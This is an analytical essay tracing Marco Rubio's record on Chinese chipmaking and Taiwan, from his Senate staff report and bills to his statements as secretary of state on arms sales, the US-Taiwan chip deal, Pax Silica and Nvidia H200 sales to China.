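BIS seems to have relaxed its line on upgrades. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades as US tool* (Wang, 2026) reported in August that Samsung and SK Hynix were increasing spending on new equipment for their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. Samsung told Reuters in October that it was modernising its plant in close co-operation with Washington, according to a Russian summary in Коммерсантъ, *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026).

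Restricting expansion in China, however, has hurt investment in the United States. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in upstate New York, but only if Washington let SK Hynix expand in Dalian, because the extra Chinese output was to help pay for the American factories. The licences had still not been granted on December 4, 2026, when sources told Reuters that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan (*SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, The Korea Times, 2026). A slump in the NAND market also contributed. In 2022 Rubio had wanted companies to build in the United States without building more in China, but Solidigm is not going ahead with new plants in either country for now.

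Congress may soon act on Rubio's complaint about legacy chips. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill, would ban the sale to China of certain essential tools for making advanced and legacy chips, according to Senate Democrats. These include immersion lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. The ban would apply to all of China, so it could undo part of the annual licences unless the final text exempts foreign-owned fabs. The bill's supporters want to pass it as part of the yearly defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported Beijing's protests at that plan in July. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed a set of chip restrictions for the defence bill on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

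### The World China Made

Rubio's last big statement on Chinese industry as a senator was *The World China Made*, a September 2024 report by his staff. It grades China's progress under Made in China 2025, the country's 2015 plan to dominate ten high-technology industries. The report finds that China led the world in four of them, including electric vehicles and shipbuilding, and had failed only in agricultural machinery. Semiconductors were among the other five, where China had made substantial progress without taking the lead.

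The staff treat the mixed evidence in the chip chapter fairly. China had spent perhaps $150 billion in a decade through state investment funds. Some of that went to Tsinghua Unigroup, a conglomerate whose decline led to corruption investigations. But Yangtze Memory Technologies, which Unigroup used to own, was reportedly making the most advanced NAND memory on the market despite American sanctions. The judgement about Yangtze Memory has held up well, since The Korea Times reports that Samsung and SK Hynix now face growing competition from the company.

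The strongest evidence of progress in processors was a 2023 Huawei phone with a 7-nanometre chip. SMIC, China's leading foundry, made the chip with older tools because export controls kept it from buying the best ones. According to the report, SMIC probably could not make such chips in large numbers at a profit. The report describes Chinese foundries as several generations behind the leading edge, and China as still reliant on foreign lithography machines, design software and advanced materials. This suggests the controls Rubio called inadequate in 2023 were having a considerable effect, though the staff wanted a future administration to refuse more licences.

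They were more worried about the chips the controls did not cover. China had 27 percent of the world's foundry capacity for chips between 20 and 45 nanometres. Citing the research firm Rhodium Group, the report says mainland China and Taiwan together could have as much as 80 percent within a decade. This, it says, "would further raise the stakes of a Taiwan contingency", meaning a crisis or war over the island.

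The 80 percent figure makes sense only with such a crisis in mind. In peacetime, Taiwanese foundries compete with Chinese ones and give buyers an alternative. In a war, the world could lose both at once, and if China won, it might control both. Rubio's own bills leave out this link between Taiwan and chips. The link takes up only one sentence, however, and concerns the chips in cars and weapons rather than the AI processors that are the usual focus. The shipbuilding chapter discusses an invasion at greater length, because China could use its car-carrying ships to land troops and vehicles.

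The section on packaging makes a serious mistake when it lists JCET and Amkor as two Chinese companies among the world's four largest for assembling, testing and packaging chips. JCET is Chinese, but Amkor is an American company based in Arizona. China does have a large share of this work, so the warning about dependence still stands, although half of its main example is wrong.

Rubio signed the foreword, the only part of the report written in his own name. In it, he warns that China leads in many of the industries that will decide this century's balance of power, "from shipbuilding to electric vehicles", and he mentions neither semiconductors nor Taiwan.

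## Rubio as Secretary of State: Taiwan policy and chip agreements since 2025

As secretary of state, Rubio has repeatedly said that American policy on Taiwan has not changed. In his main public statements he has not based that policy on chips, even when an interviewer brought up TSMC. The Commerce Department negotiated most of the agreements that are moving chip production to the United States. Rubio's State Department runs Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on.

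### A crisis before 2030

At Rubio's confirmation hearing on January 15, 2025, Jeff Merkley, a co-sponsor of Rubio's Taiwan Relations Reinforcement Act, asked him whether he would support a "porcupine strategy" of arming the island for its own defence. Rubio disliked the name but backed the idea. The aim, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee transcript, *The Nomination of Hon. Marco Rubio to Be U.S. Secretary of State* (2025), was to convince China that it might win an invasion but "the price would be too high to pay". Rubio had made the same cost-benefit argument when he was a senator.

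He added that unless Beijing decided an invasion would do China too much harm, the United States would face the problem "before the end of this decade". He had given the same deadline almost three years earlier, in May 2022, when he said an invasion could come within the decade. He cited Xi's speeches as evidence and said the official English translations never get them right.

Rubio told Senator John Curtis that China was forcing the United States to respond, because Washington had made promises to both the Philippines and Taiwan "that we intend to keep", according to the Office of Senator John Curtis. Mentioning the two together makes the American promise to Taiwan sound firmer than it is. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States, while Taiwan has only the Taiwan Relations Act and the Six Assurances, both of which Rubio had just cited. He probably did not mean to promise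 that the United States would fight for Taiwan.

Rubio gave two general rules that bear on TSMC, though he did not mention semiconductors in either exchange. He told Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who had asked about China, that the United States should not rely on "any single other nation" for a critical supply chain. He warned that within ten years Americans would depend on China for almost everything that mattered, citing medicine, films, minerals and batteries. He told David McCormick of Pennsylvania that key industries needed domestic capacity or reliable allied capacity that no one could use as leverage in a conflict. Relying on Taiwan's fabs breaks the first rule, and arguably the second, because China could blockade them.

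### The question about TSMC

On March 3, 2025, C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, joined Trump at the White House to announce that the company would invest another $100 billion in Arizona. Sixteen days later, the radio host Hugh Hewitt asked Rubio whether the meeting was "a signal of our resolve to stand by Taiwan". Rubio replied, without mentioning TSMC or chips, that policy was the same as before and that nobody should change Taiwan's status "by force or by extortion", according to the State Department's *Secretary of State Marco Rubio with Hugh Hewitt* (2025).

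Rubio's answer may reveal little about his views because he was short of time. His staff had called "ten seconds" before Hewitt's previous question, and a diplomat with no time left will usually give the standard answer. Still, Hewitt had suggested the link between chips and Taiwan's defence, and Rubio could have agreed in one sentence.

Hewitt had previously asked whether Xi could be deterred at all. Rubio called that a tough question, because Xi wanted Taiwan to be the "crown jewel" of his time in power, but he thought the United States could "delay and deter" an attack by making the consequences worse for China. Delaying an attack is a more modest goal than the one in Rubio's Senate speeches. If Xi values Taiwan that highly, the threat of worse consequences may only postpone an attack, and the value of that delay depends on how Washington uses it. Rubio did not say whether building chip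 factories elsewhere was part of the plan.

### "Unchanged"

By October 2025, people were worried that Trump might give up support for Taiwan in return for a trade deal with China. Rubio told reporters that "no one is contemplating" a deal that gave the United States better trade terms "in exchange for walking away from Taiwan", according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Says US Won't Change Taiwan Policy for China Deal* (2025).

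On May 12, 2026, before Trump's visit to Beijing that month, Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and 11 other senators from both parties wrote to Rubio, according to the Office of Senator Tim Kaine's *Kaine, Colleagues Urge Rubio to Uphold U.S. Commitments to Taiwan*. In the letter, which the U.S. Senate (2026) published, they opposed any unilateral change to U.S. policy on Taiwan and any "new declaratory policy on Taiwan". They called the island a critical technological partner and quoted a June 2017 letter to Trump which said that "we must not waver" in helping Taiwan defend itself. A footnote in the U.S. Senate copy lists Rubio as one of the eight senators who signed the 2017 letter.

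Rubio gave the reassurance two days later in Beijing, telling NBC News that US policy on Taiwan was "unchanged as of today and as of the meeting that we had here today", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (2026). He said the Chinese always raised Taiwan and "we always make clear our position, and we move on" (Washington Examiner, *Rubio says US's Taiwan policy 'unchanged' despite Xi's warning to Trump*, 2026). He also warned that using force against Taiwan would be a "terrible mistake", but avoided responding directly to Xi's warning that mishandling Taiwan could lead to a clash between the US and China, according to News On AIR's *US warns China of using force against Taiwan would be "terrible mistake"* (2026).

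He was more specific in Manila in July. China had begun coast guard operations east of Taiwan in June, and its vessels were radioing merchant ships to leave the area. Rubio said the United States had told Beijing it disagreed with the patrols, and that they ran "contrary to the spirit" of the stability the two governments were trying to build, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. 'disagrees' with China's coast guard patrols near Taiwan*. Such patrols could be practice for a blockade. Rubio spoke of freedom of navigation and of the "dramatic global impact" of a conflict between the United States and China. He did not mention chips, which would account for much of that impact.

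### The $14 billion arms package

Rubio's reassurances are harder to reconcile with the delay in arms sales to Taiwan. In December 2025 Trump approved $11.1 billion in sales, more than the Biden administration had approved in four years, a White House official told Fox News in *Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao explains Taiwan weapons pause*. But Trump had not yet formally notified Congress of a further $14 billion package. Eight senators urged him to do so before he went to Beijing, and pointed out that Congress had pre-approved the sales in January 2025, according to the Office of Senator Andy Kim's *Senator Kim Urges President Trump to Permit Taiwan Arms Sales* (2026).

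Trump did not send the notification, and his officials gave conflicting reasons for the delay. Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, told senators it was "a pause" to make sure the United States had enough munitions for its war with Iran. Trump said he had discussed the sales with Xi "in great detail" and that the package was "a very good negotiating chip". Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii read those remarks to Rubio at a hearing on June 2.

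On June 3, Rubio disputed Cao's description of the package as paused. He said it was "under review" because so large a sale affected what American factories could produce (Hou and Wu (2026), in *Proposed arms sale to Taiwan under review, not 'paused'*). He said China had reacted "very aggressively" to the December sale, which he called the largest ever to Taiwan. He added that China constantly raised arms sales, but that Washington did not consult Beijing on them. TaiwanPlus' *Rubio* also reported that he denied Beijing was influencing the decision.

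Cao and Rubio could both be right, since each was talking about a shortage of weapons. Trump's explanation is different, because a negotiating chip is useful only if the other side can get something for it. According to his office's *Schatz Presses Secretary Rubio On President Trump's China Trip*, Senator Brian Schatz said it was "pretty plain" that the president had violated one of the Six Assurances. He may be wrong on a narrow reading, because Reagan said only that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing beforehand, and a conversation is not such an agreement. But Trump had invited Beijing into decisions that the assurance was meant to keep it out of.

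The delay also goes against Rubio's 2022 Senate weapons bill, which would have moved Taiwan's orders to the front of the queue. On September 23, 2026, he said the United States had to balance sales to Taiwan against its own needs, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. arms sales to Taiwan a complex issue, still under review* (2026). The war with Iran had used up a lot of munitions, which is a reasonable explanation for the change. Even so, 20 months from pre-approval to "still under review" would have seemed very slow to Rubio as a senator, when he thought Taiwan might be invaded this decade. ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reported that the package was still on hold six days after Rubio's remarks.

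### The autumn summits

Trump received Xi at the White House on September 24, 2026. The summit produced new arrangements on trade and AI but left Taiwan unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). This time the American ambassador in Beijing said that U.S. policy on Taiwan had not changed (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi talks* (2026)).

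Rubio spoke by telephone with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, on November 11, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. China described the call as "positive and constructive", and the State Department published no account of its own that day, according to The Straits Times' *China's foreign minister says call with US' Rubio was 'positive and constructive'* (2026). Rubio's reported remarks to journalists the day before were about a possible three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin.

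Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 to do the "right thing" on Taiwan or risk a major setback in relations, according to a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua cited in The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Xinhua also reported that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). American officials have used that language for decades, though Beijing would prefer them to say that the United States opposes independence. If Xinhua's account is accurate, Trump used wording that the State Department had removed from its public fact sheet on Taiwan in February 2025, a few weeks after Rubio took over.

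### Who made the chip agreements

At his confirmation hearing, Rubio told McCormick that the Commerce Department would handle much of the administration's trade policy, and it has. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stood with Trump and Wei when TSMC raised its Arizona pledge from $65 billion to $165 billion in March 2025. The company raised it again in 2026, to $265 billion. TSMC made these investment plans itself, under the threat of tariffs and with big American customers asking for more chips, and Rubio is not known to have had a part in them.

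Lutnick's department also led the talks on the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced on January 15, 2026. The United States agreed to cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent. Taiwanese companies were to invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production, and Taiwan's government would provide at least another $250 billion in credit guarantees.

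The deal rewards companies for building in the United States by exempting some of their imports from any tariffs on chips. While a Taiwanese company is building a plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times. A company with a new fab for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. If it used all of the later allowance, 40 percent of its duty-free supply to the American market would be made in the United States, and the rest could still come from Taiwan.

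Pax Silica is the only chip agreement run by Rubio's State Department. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025 with a group of partner countries, and Taiwan took part as a guest. In January 2026, American and Taiwanese officials issued a joint statement supporting its principles at their regular economic dialogue. The statement covered supply chains and included no promise to defend Taiwan.

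Rubio credited Helberg for Pax Silica at the June 2026 hearing. He called it a "global consortium" of 13 or 14 countries covering everything AI needs, from minerals to chips, according to Rev's transcript, *State Department Senate Budget Hearing*. He said the United States led the world in AI but that its lead was "not irreversible". He also hoped the group would persuade other countries to match American controls on chipmaking tools. This is the clearest link he has drawn in office between chips and AI, and he did not mention Taiwan in making it.

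### Does moving production endanger Taiwan?

The agreements divide people who want to protect Taiwan. Every fab in Arizona reduces the harm a blockade could do to the United States. But it also reduces what the United States would lose by staying out of a war, and many Taiwanese fear this would make Americans less willing to help them.

Lutnick argued the reverse in September 2025, saying that the United States would struggle to defend Taiwan if it depended on the island for nearly all its advanced chips, because a war would cut off the supply to American forces and industry. He proposed that each side make half of the chips the United States uses. After the January deal, he set a goal of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America.

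Taipei rejected both numbers. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, its chief negotiator, said Taiwan had not agreed to an even split. In February 2026 she called moving 40 percent "impossible", because the industry depends on a network of suppliers and engineers that took decades to build. Her government is happy for companies to expand abroad as long as they keep growing at home, but wants their overseas plants to use less advanced processes than the newest ones in Taiwan.

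Rubio has not publicly taken a side, but in June he stated a principle close to Lutnick's. Speaking about China and critical minerals, he told the Foreign Relations Committee that the United States "cannot depend on one country for 90% of anything". Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, so applying the same principle there would mean moving much of that production off the island.

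He could hold that view without abandoning Taiwan. In 2021 he argued that losing the island would destroy American alliances everywhere, and the argument would be just as strong even if TSMC made all its chips in Phoenix. The fear in Taipei is of a president who cares more about chips than alliances, and Trump's complaint that Taiwan took America's chip business gives that fear some basis.

For the next few years, the dispute matters less than either side suggests. TSMC's third Arizona fab is due by the end of the decade, and Rubio expects a crisis by 2030. If he is right, the United States will still need Taiwan's factories when the crisis comes, and most of the risk that the new fabs are supposed to remove will remain.

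### Selling AI chips to China

In May 2023 Rubio complained that Nvidia was selling China weakened processors that were still better than anything made there. Trump went much further in December 2025, saying Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second most advanced AI processor, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Lutnick told a hearing in February 2026 that the detailed licence terms had been "worked out together with the State Department" (BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026)). His account ties Rubio's department to those terms, but not necessarily to the decision to allow the sales.

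Rubio's 2023 standard would rule out selling the H200 to China, even though Nvidia has better chips. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that Huawei's newest AI chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Lutnick defended the administration's policy in April, telling senators that it was keeping back the "best chips", meaning the Blackwell line (Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026)). He added that China had not yet bought any H200s.

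Imported AI chips matter so much to China because it makes so few of its own. Feith cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States will produce advanced AI computing capacity equal to about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 processors in 2026, and that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 B300s. In *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer urged senators to ask Rubio about reports that a loophole had let China acquire "potentially hundreds of thousands" of advanced American chips. If 150,000 of those chips each matched a B300, their combined capacity would exceed Huawei's estimated output for the year.

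TSMC makes most of this "American" output in Taiwan, so the lead over China that Rubio wants to sustain also depends on the island.

At a hearing in June, Schatz asked Rubio why the United States would want to sell China "our second best chips". Schatz's office published the question without Rubio's reply. Earlier in the hearing, Rubio had agreed with Ricketts that controls on chipmaking tools were critical, and said they mattered most at "the high end", for chips that are "not legacy". In 2023, he and Josh Hawley had criticized the Biden administration for leaving legacy chips out of its controls. After Rubio's remarks at the hearing, Ricketts asked him to support the MATCH Act, which would cover tools for making both legacy and advanced chips. Rubio thanked him but did not commit to supporting it.

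Rubio's positions on chipmaking tools and chips can be reconciled. A government might sell China good processors while denying it the machines to make its own, so that Chinese developers stay dependent on American suppliers. But Rubio argued against selling China such processors as a senator, and he has not publicly explained why it is now acceptable. His silence doesn't show that he has changed his mind, because a Secretary of State rarely contradicts the president in public.
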